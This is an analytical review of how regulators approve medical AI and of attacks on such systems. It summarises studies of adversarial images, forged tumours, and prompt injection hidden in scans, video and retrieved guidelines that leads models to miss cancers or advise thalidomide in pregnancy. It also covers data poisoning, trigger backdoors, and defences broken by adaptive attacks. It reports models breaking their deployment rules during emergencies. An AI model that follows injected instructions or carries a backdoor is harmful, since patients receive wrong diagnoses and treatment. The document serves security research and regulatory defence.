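A predetermined change control plan answers the objection that approval assumes a fixed product, as long as the maker retrains the model in steps, because each version is then a locked model that has passed an agreed test. Gilbert, Fenech and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices*, saw only minor problems with regulating periodically retrained models under the older rules. Continuous learning is harder to fit into this approach. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When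 AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that a test result normally stays valid until the next update, but a model that learns while it serves users has no stable period between updates.

Even a perfect change control plan leaves two problems. The hospital around the device is part of the system and can change in ways the maker never listed. A plan also can't give a stated use to a model that lacks one, because section 515C requires the device to keep its intended use through every change. Neither problem is fatal for the locked imaging tools that make up most of FDA's list, but the lack of a stated use is the main problem for language models.

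### Language models and agents

A large language model can explain a blood test, suggest a diagnosis and draft a referral letter in one conversation. Risk management under ISO 14971 starts from the intended use and identifies hazards from there, so it has no obvious starting point for such a model. Even a general model adapted to one medical task keeps its other abilities. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that these abilities conflict with the method the MDR expects.

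In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether instructions could keep a general-purpose model in a narrower role. They used 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. An opening prompt told the model that it was a support tool in a doctor's office without FDA authorisation, so it could inform a clinician's judgment but not replace or direct it. The researchers then asked for preventive care advice, then for help in an emergency such as a cardiac arrest or a stroke, and finally asked for help while posing as a desperate intern who didn't know what to do. They covered five specialties and ran each scenario five times, for 25 responses per model to each request. They then repeated the tests with a longer prompt that added 48 examples from FDA's guidance.

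The table shows the share of final responses that would count as the work of a medical device, such as naming a specific treatment in an emergency.

| Request | GPT-4, rules only | GPT-4, rules and examples | Llama-3, rules only | Llama-3, rules and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Plea from the intern | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

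The models followed the rules when little was at stake but often broke them in an emergency. The 48 examples did not change the overall rate of rule-breaking in emergencies, and the intern's plea, which the researchers had designed as a way around the rules, was mostly unnecessary.

Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, but this seems inconsistent with their own list of selected recommendations. Llama-3's recommendations in that list include aspirin for anaphylaxis, opioid overdose and acute stroke, and doctors must rule out bleeding before giving aspirin for a stroke.

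The study has limits. Both models are now old, and better prompts might have worked. Some of the "device-like" answers were ordinary first aid, such as giving naloxone for an overdose. More importantly, the researchers measured what the models did, but whether a product is a device under American law depends on what its maker intends it to do.

That legal test lets a maker keep a chatbot outside device law by disclaiming medical use. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which can draw on a user's health records, in January 2026, it stated that the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), an article by two students, argues that such a disclaimer is not enough. FDA may infer intent from a product's design and from what the maker knows about its customers, and the students count the lack of safeguards against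 diagnostic use as a design choice. Their argument is plausible but has no clear limit, since it could also apply to search engines, which people use to diagnose themselves.

Warnings inside the conversation have also become rare. EMARKETER, a market research firm, cites a study in which disclaimers appeared in 26 percent of AI answers to medical queries in 2022 and 1 percent in 2025.

AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than only answer questions, have even more possible uses. If an agent can take any of 20 actions in a hospital's record system, such as ordering a test or messaging a patient, a five-step task has 3.2 million possible sequences. The maker can still test common tasks and block dangerous actions, but it can't describe each change in behaviour in advance, as a PCCP requires. If another company supplies and updates the underlying model, the maker may not even control the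 changes.

### What FDA has discussed and what it leaves out

FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, has held two meetings on generative AI. The first, on 20 and 21 November 2024, covered how to oversee generative AI devices over their whole life, according to Covington's *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices* (2025). The second, on 6 November 2025, covered mental health, including what evidence FDA should ask for before sale and what monitoring afterwards. By December 2025, FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health, according to Venable's *The Mind, the Machine, and the Model Drift* (2025).

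FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records the chair's statement that the second meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools. The committee discussed products intended to diagnose or treat psychiatric conditions, although many people confide in general chatbots instead. Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025), in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck*, cite documented harms, including suicides, and argue that regulators should treat models that behave like therapists as medical devices.

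For software aimed at clinicians, FDA narrowed its oversight in January 2026. Under a law from 2016, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and single test results.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional review the basis for the recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

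Under FDA's reading, software that gives a single diagnosis or treatment instead of a list of options fails the third criterion. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) keeps that reading, but FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The table gives some of FDA's examples.

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA still oversees the software as a device |
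|---|---|
| Predicts future heart and circulatory problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts such a problem within the next 24 hours |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms and recent treatment | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Drafts a report, with a diagnosis, from a radiologist's findings | Also finds the abnormality in the image |
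| Recommends surgical referral or conservative care for chronic back pain | Does the same for acute back pain after an injury |

The FDA still reviews software for urgent uses because a hurried clinician has no time to check its reasoning. Software that advises patients or their carers also remains a device unless another FDA policy exempts it. The emergency answers in Weissman's study would therefore still count as device-like, but a language model that reads a patient's notes and suggests one non-urgent treatment to a doctor could avoid review.

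The maker of such a tool needs neither a PCCP nor a threat model that satisfies FDA, and it can replace the tool's AI model every month. FDA relies on the clinician to catch mistakes. But if an attacker has altered the patient's record, a clinician who checks the recommendation against that record will find that the two match.

The FDA commissioner presented the change, along with a looser policy on wellness products, as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, found it unusual for FDA to make changes of this size without asking for public comment. The older guidance was also criticized by some, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, who argued that FDA had added conditions that weren't in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision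 Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

### Comparing new devices with old ones

Sceptics also doubt the reviews that do take place. Most AI-enabled devices reach the American market through a 510(k), which compares them with a predicate. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, examined all 168 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised in 2024. FDA cleared 159 of them (94.6 percent) through a 510(k). The makers relied on 141 different main predicates, 50 of which were not on FDA's list of AI-enabled devices. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) traced more than a third of the AI-enabled devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 to products without AI.

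Some devices differ more from their predicates. *How Far Can a 510(k) Predicate Stretch?*, an analysis of 1,457 records by the consultancy Innolitics, found at least 85 devices cleared against a predicate for a different part of the body and at least 35 against one that used a different type of imaging. In one case, a desktop urine analyser was the predicate for an app that reads test strips with a phone camera.

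A predicate without AI can still set a fair standard for accuracy. If new software measures tumours as well as its predicate does, it hardly matters whether the predicate used a trained model. But such a predicate is little help in judging resistance to attack. Software without a trained model has no training data to poison, so a reviewer can't use it to decide how well the new device should be protected against poisoning. If the predicate is an AI tool that nobody tested against altered images, the new device can match it without any such test.

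Weak evidence can also pass from one device to the next. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trials of 1,357 AI-enabled devices that FDA had cleared by December 2025. They could link only 2.5 percent of the devices to registered prospective trials, and just three studies measured outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths or readmissions, according to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices*. The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes* quotes them as blaming substantial equivalence for letting gaps in evidence "propagate through chains of predicate devices". Their search could not count unpublished tests that makers sent to FDA. A program that outlines organs on a scan may not need a mortality trial, but the low figure is more troubling for tools used to decide who gets treated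 first.

### The regulators' reply

Regulators can answer that a review covers more than the predicate. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* explains that the predicate also determines the special controls, which are requirements specific to a type of device. The submission may also include clinical studies, software tests and cybersecurity tests.

They can also answer that approval covers more than the product itself. A maker must run a quality system, which FDA can inspect, for designing, testing and correcting its products. After sale, the maker must investigate complaints and report serious harm. FDA also has some influence over how clinics use a device. When it authorised IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease, it required a training programme that covered how to take good images.

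This is a good answer for an imaging tool that its maker retrains twice a year, because the regulator oversees an organisation that can respond to change. It is a much weaker answer to the system view, because a maker's quality system doesn't control how many nurses a hospital has on duty. It doesn't work for a chatbot whose maker says it is not for medical use, because none of these duties apply.

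### Other ways to authorise a model

Under **time-limited authorisation**, an approval would expire unless the maker showed that the device still worked. Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, proposes periodic revalidation for some devices whose output is unpredictable and whose errors could cause serious harm, while existing safety processes would cover the rest. The main objection is the workload. If all 1,357 devices in Abulibdeh's study came up for renewal every two years, roughly the interval Feng and colleagues suggested, FDA would have almost 680 renewals a year, about four times the number of AI-enabled devices it authorised in 2024. Limiting renewal to the riskiest devices would help, but a model that changes monthly would still change 24 times between reviews.

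**Supervised deployment.** A device could start in a few hospitals under close observation and be used more widely if it performs well. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, Abulibdeh and colleagues want FDA to ask for evidence in stages, as it does for drugs, with tests on past data before clearance, studies in real workflows around the time of clearance, and trials of patient outcomes afterwards. In the meantime, they suggest that hospitals keep lists of approved AI tools and track how each one performs. Supervision depends on people noticing errors, though, and people tend to over-rely on automated advice. A small hospital may also see too few patients with a given disease to tell whether a model is failing or its errors are due to chance.

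**Licensing AI like clinicians.** Gerke and colleagues suggest that a hospital should treat an AI tool as an employee rather than a purchase, and assess it continuously. They compare the hospital-level approvals they propose with British fertility regulation, under which a clinic needs a licence for certain techniques and a further approval for each patient. A licence for the model itself would suit language models better because, like a doctor's licence, it could cover a broad field of practice instead of one task. Weissman and colleagues raise a similar possibility, an authorisation for "generalized" decision support, but say that nobody yet knows the best way to assess a system with such broad uses. Medical exams work partly because a person who can treat pneumonia and explain the treatment can probably be trusted with bronchitis. A model's abilities can be much more uneven, and a flaw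 in it affects every hospital that uses it.

Weissman and colleagues also mention licensing the company instead of the model, which would avoid reviewing each product but might not ensure that each one is safe. FDA tested a version of this in its Software Precertification pilot and concluded in 2022 that it would need new legislation to implement such a scheme.

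## Can attacks on medical AI models be tested for before sale?

Neither FDA's draft guidance on AI nor Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets a minimum level of resistance to evasion for models. To set one, a regulator would need a test that measures resistance before the device goes on sale. If security fits within ordinary risk management, such a test should work much like a penetration test. The sceptical view is that a regulator cannot use tests on a finite set of inputs to predict what an attacker will find.

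### Average error and worst-case error

A maker usually measures accuracy on a random sample of patients. If a model reads 3,000 randomly chosen scans without a mistake, the maker can be 95 percent confident that the model's error rate on similar patients is below about 1 in 1,000. This test limits only the average error rate, while an attacker looks for the worst input they can produce, which a random sample will almost never contain.

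An attacker might make each pixel of a 32-by-32 greyscale image up to four steps lighter or darker on the usual 256-step scale. Each of the 1,024 pixels then has nine possible values, which gives about 10<sup>977</sup> versions of the image. A person would struggle to tell these versions apart, and a tester who tried a million of them at random would cover almost none.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, used the same four-step limit on five public collections of small medical images. They ran a standard attack program that searches for the most damaging change to each image, rather than sampling changes at random. The accuracy of ordinary models fell to practically zero, while models given adversarial training kept between 57 and 74 percent.

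Another of their experiments helps explain the collapse. They altered training images until a model put each one in a wrong category, then labelled the images with those wrong categories. To a specialist, the whole set would have looked mislabelled. A new model trained only on this set still scored 81.6 percent at detecting pneumonia in genuine chest X-rays, where guessing would score 50. It must have learned patterns that people cannot see. Models rely on such patterns because they help classify ordinary patients' images, but a tiny change to an image can reverse them.

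Adversarial training discourages this reliance but lowers accuracy on unaltered images, from 88.6 to 76.1 percent for tissue images and from 82.9 to 72.6 percent for retinal scans. A maker who accepts such a loss to stop an attack that may never come will harm patients. But when Mouton and colleagues blurred the retinal scans or added noise and other distortions, the adversarially trained model scored 60.9 percent and the ordinary one 27.7 percent, so the training may also help when a hospital buys a new scanner. The images were tiny and the researchers tested only one type of network, so the trade-off in a commercial product could be quite different.

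### Small changes and billing fraud

The vulnerability has been publicly known for years. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) built three classifiers modelled on leading systems of the time, to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, a collapsed lung on chest X-rays and melanoma in skin images. They attacked each classifier with image changes too small to see and with a visible patch on the image. In some tests the attacker had access to the model itself, and in others only to a similar model trained separately.

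| Images | Retina: accuracy | Chest X-ray: accuracy | Skin: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Invisible changes, attacker has the model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible changes, attacker has a similar model | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch, attacker has the model | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch, attacker has a similar model | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch taken from a real image, for comparison | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

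Keeping the model secret gave only partial protection, since attacks designed on a similar model usually worked on the real one.

An attacker needs access to the image file to make the invisible changes. If the camera signs each file, an outsider on the hospital network cannot make these changes without invalidating the signature. An attacker can use a patch without access to the file. Finlayson and colleagues describe an eye doctor who attaches one to the camera lens, so that the camera records an image that is already altered and would give it a valid signature.

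That doctor is typical of the attackers they worry about, who are insiders with a financial motive. They expected insurers to start asking for a model to confirm certain diagnoses before paying. They cite a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. If an insurer's model had to agree that each operation was necessary, such a doctor could alter pictures of borderline lesions until it agreed. A human reviewer would find it hard to object because the true diagnosis was doubtful. Insurers could also cheat, by altering images of mildly diseased eyes to avoid paying for surgery.

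An insurer could detect the simpler fraud of submitting a picture of someone else's melanoma by comparing it with the patient's earlier images, since retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are often nearly as distinctive as fingerprints. An adversarial change to the patient's own image leaves those identifying features intact. Hospital security would not stop this fraud, because the attacker owns the clinic. The argument depends, however, on how much insurers come to rely on models.

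### Altered scans that also fool doctors

Attackers can also change what an image shows. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) trained a generative model to add lung tumours to CT scans or remove them. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 80 scans without knowing that some had been altered. Thirty had added tumours, 30 had tumours removed and 20 were genuine. The added tumours fooled the radiologists in about 99 percent of readings, and the removals did so in about 96 percent. The radiologists were almost always right about the genuine scans.

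Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. Added tumours still fooled them 70 percent of the time and removed tumours 90 percent, though the paper's introduction gives 60 and 87 percent. Neither set of figures is precise, because with three readers and five scans of each kind, one reading changes a rate by almost seven percentage points. The warning evidently helped more with added tumours than with removed ones.

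The researchers also tested a lung-screening model that had won a million-dollar competition. They write that the attack fooled the model completely, but their detailed results show that it still found cancer in four of the 30 patients whose tumours they had removed from the scans.

To carry out the attack, someone must intercept a scan on its way from the scanner to the radiologist. With a hospital's permission, the researchers hid a small device beside a CT scanner in 30 seconds and intercepted an unencrypted scan of a medical dummy. The hospital's imaging software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told them that its customers did not usually encrypt this traffic. The standard file format for medical images already allowed scanners to sign their files, but the researchers had never seen a hospital use the feature. Security measures already available in 2019 would therefore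 have stopped this route, but they were not in ordinary use.

If an attacker has drawn a convincing tumour on a scan, even a perfect diagnostic model should report a tumour, so testing the model would not help. The remedy is to authenticate the image, as in FDA's approach, and a maker can test the authentication before sale with conventional methods.

A larger study of mammograms shows that a human check adds little. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) tested a breast cancer model built from the images of 1,284 women, using generative models to insert or remove cancerous tissue. Of the 363 test images that the model had originally classified correctly, 251 (69 percent) fooled it after they were altered. Removing cancer worked in 42 of 44 cases and inserting it in 209 of 319. As with the CT scans, the attacker would need access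 to the files before anyone read them, and signatures would expose the change.

Five breast-imaging radiologists then tried to tell real images from fakes. They recognised between 29 and 71 percent of the fakes, and experience made no obvious difference. Zhou and colleagues next showed them 100 real images beside their altered versions, then tested them on new images. Two readers improved, one from 51 to 65 percent and the other from 35 to 51. Two stayed about the same, and the least experienced fell from 44 to 27. One of the readers who improved also became more suspicious of real images, correctly accepting 49 percent of them, down from 65. The readers saw reduced-resolution images without patient histories or earlier scans, so radiologists with that information and full-resolution images might catch some of the fakes they missed. Even so, a maker could not reasonably list detection by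 radiologists as a strong control against this attack.

### Instructions hidden in images and text

Unlike older image classifiers, language models are vulnerable to prompt injection. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* describes this as an attack in which someone supplies input that the model interprets as instructions rather than data. The instructions may be in the user's message or in something else the model reads, such as a scan or a medical guideline.

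Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested four models that accept both images and text. They used 18 images of confirmed cancers, including CT scans, endoscopy pictures and tissue slides, and ran 594 attacks that inserted an instruction to describe the organ as healthy. The models missed between 17 and 41 percent of the cancers without the instruction and between 57 and 92 percent with it. On GPT-4o and Reka Core, text too faint or too small for a person to notice worked about as well as obvious text. Faint text was much less effective on the two Claude models.

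The attacker needed access only to the model's input. Clusmann and colleagues point out that patients often bring scans from outside clinics on a disc, so someone could insert the instruction before the hospital receives the file. If the outside clinic signs an image that already contains the instruction, the hospital's signature check will accept it. A malicious browser extension could also alter a request on its way to the model, though a hospital could prevent that by controlling what staff install.

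Live video gives an attacker more chances. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) gave four models 100 short clips and set them tasks such as detecting bleeding, polyps or a surgical sponge. The researchers added misleading text to the written request or displayed it in the video.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | Misleading text in the request | Misleading text throughout the video |
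|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% |

In a separate test on clips with visible bleeding, Zhang and colleagues asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of blood before giving an answer. This raised Qwen's accuracy under attack from 42 to 67 percent but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50 to 37 percent. A maker that switches models therefore cannot assume that a safeguard tested on the old one will work on the new one. An attacker would probably act between the endoscopy equipment and the model, where encryption and authentication would stop most outsiders.

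Written advice can be just as easy to manipulate. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. They added instructions to some conversations telling the model to recommend an unsuitable treatment, sometimes citing invented research. The models gave the unsafe advice in 102 of 108 conversations with these instructions and in 4 of 108 without them. The researchers then tried to make three flagship models of the time recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did so in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four of five.

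In the main test, the attacker needed malicious code in the user's browser. A hospital might block such code on its own computers, but it can't do so on a patient's laptop. An attacker with such code could probably also change the answer shown on the screen, whatever the model had replied, so a regulator can learn less from this experiment about the danger of these models than the success rate suggests.

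Attackers can also tamper with a document that the model consults, which is more troubling. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) evaluates 13 publicly downloadable models using a collection of 9,697 medical test items, about 1,200 of them attacks. When the malicious instruction was in the user's question, 64 to 98 percent of answers counted as seriously harmful, depending on the model. When it was in a retrieved document, such as a fake guideline update, 2 to 64 percent did. Models adapted for medicine tended to do worse than general ones on the tampered documents.

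These rates probably overstate the danger somewhat. Another language model judged the answers, and the researchers counted its unreadable judgments, more than a quarter of the total, as unsafe. Every document attack also began with the tampered document already supplied to the model, so the test did not measure how hard that step would be for an attacker. Access controls can stop an outsider from editing a hospital's own library, but they do not help if the hospital imports a document that someone has already tampered with. A virus scanner is not designed to flag a paragraph of medical advice.

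Lee, Jang and Choi also tried several simple defences. Rewriting the user's question to remove suspicious commands lowered one model's rate of serious harm from 66 to 51 percent. No model had a lower rate against direct attacks. Telling a model to prioritise its original instructions sometimes raised the rate, from 88 to 100 percent for one small medical model. A combined defence increased the share of harmless questions that another medical model refused from 16 to 34 percent.

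Newer models have replaced most of the ones in these studies, so the exact rates are out of date. This is a problem for approval before sale, because the evidence can become outdated before a regulator finishes reviewing it.

### Attackers who know the defence

An obvious approach is to collect known attacks and require every device to withstand them. Some of the newest tests of imaging models don't include attacks designed to defeat a particular model. *MedFM-Robust* (2026), for example, describes 40 kinds of image distortion across eight types of medical imaging. On questions about images, medical models lost less than 20 percent of their performance, while the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 54 percent. These results are useful evidence of how models handle poor images and unfamiliar equipment.

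*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) includes deliberate attacks on seven collections of small medical images. It describes the results as "stress testing rather than formal robustness assurance" that does not cover attackers who adapt. Researchers also keep inventing attacks that an older list would omit. *When Background Matters* (2026) presents one that changes only the background of a medical image, outside the area a doctor would examine, and needs no access to the target model.

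A longer list would not solve the problem, because the maker can design a defence around whatever is on it, and a real attacker can study that defence and try something else. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) credits Florian Tramèr and colleagues with establishing, for adversarial examples, that researchers must test a defence against an attacker who knows it and adapts to it.

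*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models with attacks tailored to each one. Most of the defences had been reported to stop nearly all attacks, but the tailored attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. Against two defences that mark or repeat the instructions the model should trust, a standard set of attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, while adapted attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. The researchers also ran a competition in which over 500 participants got past the defences in every scenario. None of the defences was specific to medicine, but there is no obvious reason to expect similar ones to work better in a medical chatbot.

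An attacker can improve their chance of success just by trying repeatedly. If a filter stops 99 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. An attacker who learns from each failure will usually need fewer attempts.

A fixed test is therefore much more informative when a model fails than when it passes. The high failure rates in the medical studies are good evidence of weakness, but the few encouraging results are less reliable. In Clusmann's study, for example, an instruction to behave ethically cut the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 65 to 28 percent, but the researchers did not report rewriting the attacks to get around the instruction.

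A regulator could ask for adaptive testing instead. The testers would know how the defence works, have a stated level of access and keep revising their attacks until they used up a set budget. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a small version of this for AI agents that browse the web, in which an attacker gets up to ten rounds of feedback from the defended system. A device maker might report that two specialists with a full copy of the model spent 20 days attacking it, and list what they achieved.

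Nasr and colleagues would set a higher standard. They assume an attacker with ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. That effort matters for a device, because FDA assesses security by exploitability. If specialists would need three weeks and a stolen copy of the model to break it, the risk may be acceptable for software that measures bone age. But testing would only estimate the effort required. Later techniques could make the estimate obsolete, and the maker would have to repeat the work for each retrained version.

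### What a proof can guarantee

Mathematics offers a way to rule out future attacks as well as known ones. For an image x, a model f and a limit ε (epsilon), a maker can try to prove that

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ that alters no pixel by more than ε.

If the proof succeeds, no attack that stays within the limit can change the model's answer for that image. Researchers call this certified robustness.

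One technique passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If a pixel has the value 100 and ε is 4, the calculation starts with the range 96 to 104, then works out the lowest and highest value that each later part of the network could produce. If the lowest possible score for "tumour" is still above the highest possible score for "healthy", no attack within the starting ranges can change the answer. The calculated ranges tend to become wider than necessary at each layer, so for a large network the proof often fails even when no successful attack exists. In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues noted that methods with such guarantees worked only on small datasets or left accuracy too low.

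Each proof also covers only one image. If a maker obtains proofs for 800 of 1,000 randomly chosen test scans, it can estimate that about 80 percent of similar patients' scans would resist every change within the limit. This is stronger evidence than a list of failed attacks, but still an average over patients. An attacker who can choose the patient will look among the other 20 percent, which probably includes many of the borderline cases that suit a fraudster.

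A more basic problem is that realistic attacks do not stay within a small ε. Suppose a tumour is 60 brightness steps lighter than the tissue around it. Erasing it changes those pixels by 60 steps, far beyond a limit of 4. Raising the limit cannot solve this, because a model that correctly classifies the scans with and without the tumour can have a guarantee for both only below 30 steps. At 30, an image halfway between the two scans would be within the limit for both, so the model would have to give it both answers.

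A patch or a clearly legible instruction also changes some pixels by a large amount. For text, a small change is hard to define, because adding "not" to a sentence about a drug is a tiny edit that should change a safe model's answer. A proof can therefore show that an image classifier resists subtle changes to pixels, but altered anatomy and hidden instructions need other controls.

### Whether the threat is real

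The experiments described here were simulations, reader studies or tests carried out with permission. A critic can fairly ask for evidence that attacks have injured patients, and whether makers should spend money testing for attacks when ordinary errors already hurt people.

The usual reply is that existing reporting would be unlikely to reveal such an attack. A doctor who discovers a missed cancer has little reason to suspect tampering when an ordinary mistake explains it. In the CT study, radiologists who had not been warned about tampering reported nothing abnormal, except that one noticed some noise where a tumour had been removed. If hospitals recognised one attack in 50 on average, there would still be a 36 percent chance that they had recognised none after 50 attacks. An absence of reports would therefore be weak evidence that attacks are not happening.

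The critic's better argument is that criminals have easier options. Someone who has broken into a hospital's network can demand a ransom for its records without learning to forge a tumour, and a dishonest clinic can bill for a more expensive procedure without altering an image. This is a good reason to put network security ahead of making a scan-reading model perfectly resistant to attack. The argument is weaker for hidden instructions, which can take no more skill than writing a sentence, and for any system in which a model's answer decides who gets paid.

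Better records would help settle the matter. Finlayson and colleagues suggested that imaging devices store a hash of every image at the moment of capture, so that investigators could later check whether the image had been altered. A hospital could then examine a sample of serious misdiagnoses for tampering instead of waiting for someone to suspect it. The check would miss a patch on the lens, because the hash would be made from an image that already included the patch.

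## Can an attacker corrupt the data a device learns from?

An attacker who can tamper with a model's training data can change how the model makes decisions, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns in its guidance on AI data. This is called data poisoning, and one successful attack can affect every hospital that installs the updated model until someone finds the problem. An evasion attack changes the model's answer to only one input, so the attacker has to repeat it for every patient.

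If a maker never retrains its model, attackers can poison the training data only before sale, but quarterly retraining gives them four more chances a year, often through data from clinics the maker doesn't control. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), which maps attacks on healthcare systems built on language models, lists scheduled retraining among the conditions for poisoning, along with access to the training data and a lack of filtering.

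A backdoor is the hardest kind of poisoning to find. The attacker adds training examples that link a trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of a scan, to a wrong answer. The retrained model works normally except on inputs that contain the trigger.

### From the clinic to the update

Suppose the maker of the hypothetical brain-scan tool collects new scans from hospitals, has specialists label them, retrains the model, tests it and releases it. An attacker could interfere at any of these steps.

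| Step | How corruption could enter | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | A hospital employee adds altered scans, or a supplier's collection already contains them | Signatures from the scanner, a record of where each file came from, limits on who can add files |
| Labelling | Someone marks scans with bleeds as healthy | A second specialist labels a sample without seeing the first label |
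| Retraining | Someone alters the maker's stored data, or the maker starts from a poisoned model it downloaded | Restricted access, hashes of the data, checks on outside components |
| Acceptance test | The trigger is absent from the test, or the attacker has corrupted the test labels too | Test data from a separate source, stored where developers can't reach them |
| Release | Someone replaces the approved model on its way to hospitals | Signed updates, release to a few hospitals first, a way back to the old version |

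An attacker may already work in the hospital. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) assumes the attacker is an insider, such as a radiology technician or research coordinator, who can contribute data as part of the job but has no access to the model's code.

Abtahi and colleagues describe eight hypothetical scenarios, including one that needs no insider. An attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms. AI note-taking software records the visits, and the health system later trains its diagnostic models on the records. The estimated cost is $20,000 to $200,000. Signatures and hashes would not help, because the records accurately report what the patients said. Abtahi and colleagues rate their confidence in this scenario as low and know of no precedent.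 An attacker would also struggle to keep several hundred paid strangers quiet.

### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

A large training set may not protect a model from a few bad examples, even if they are mixed with millions of good ones. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish.

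Models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger when their training data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack did not work with 100. For the largest models, which were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the training data.

The researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further for a particular purpose, which is closer to what many device makers do. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

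These results are a reason not to rely on percentage limits. If a maker lets each hospital supply at most 2 percent of the new training data, a hospital can supply 200 scans to a set of 10,000 but 20,000 scans to a set of a million. The number of scans an attacker needs may be about the same for both sets.

Souly and colleagues did not show that their backdoors would survive the further training developers normally use to make a language model safe. In one experiment, continued training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor.

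The evidence for medical devices is less direct. Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise healthcare AI, usually with a success rate of at least 60 percent. But much of the imaging evidence comes from standard datasets of everyday photographs, and none of the experiments described here attacked a marketed medical device. The experiments make poisoning a plausible threat to a commercial stroke detector, but they don't show that 250 poisoned scans would be enough to compromise one.

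*SoK* (Chang, 2024), a survey of security research on healthcare AI, finds that the research covers attacks and clinical settings very unevenly. As part of this work, 106 healthcare practitioners assessed how realistic the commonly assumed attacks are.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data can make an attack work better. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Homeopathic Learning* with a small network that reads handwritten digits. They put a white patch in the corner of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. After training, the network misread 9.8 percent of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7, although none of the poisoned examples showed those digits.

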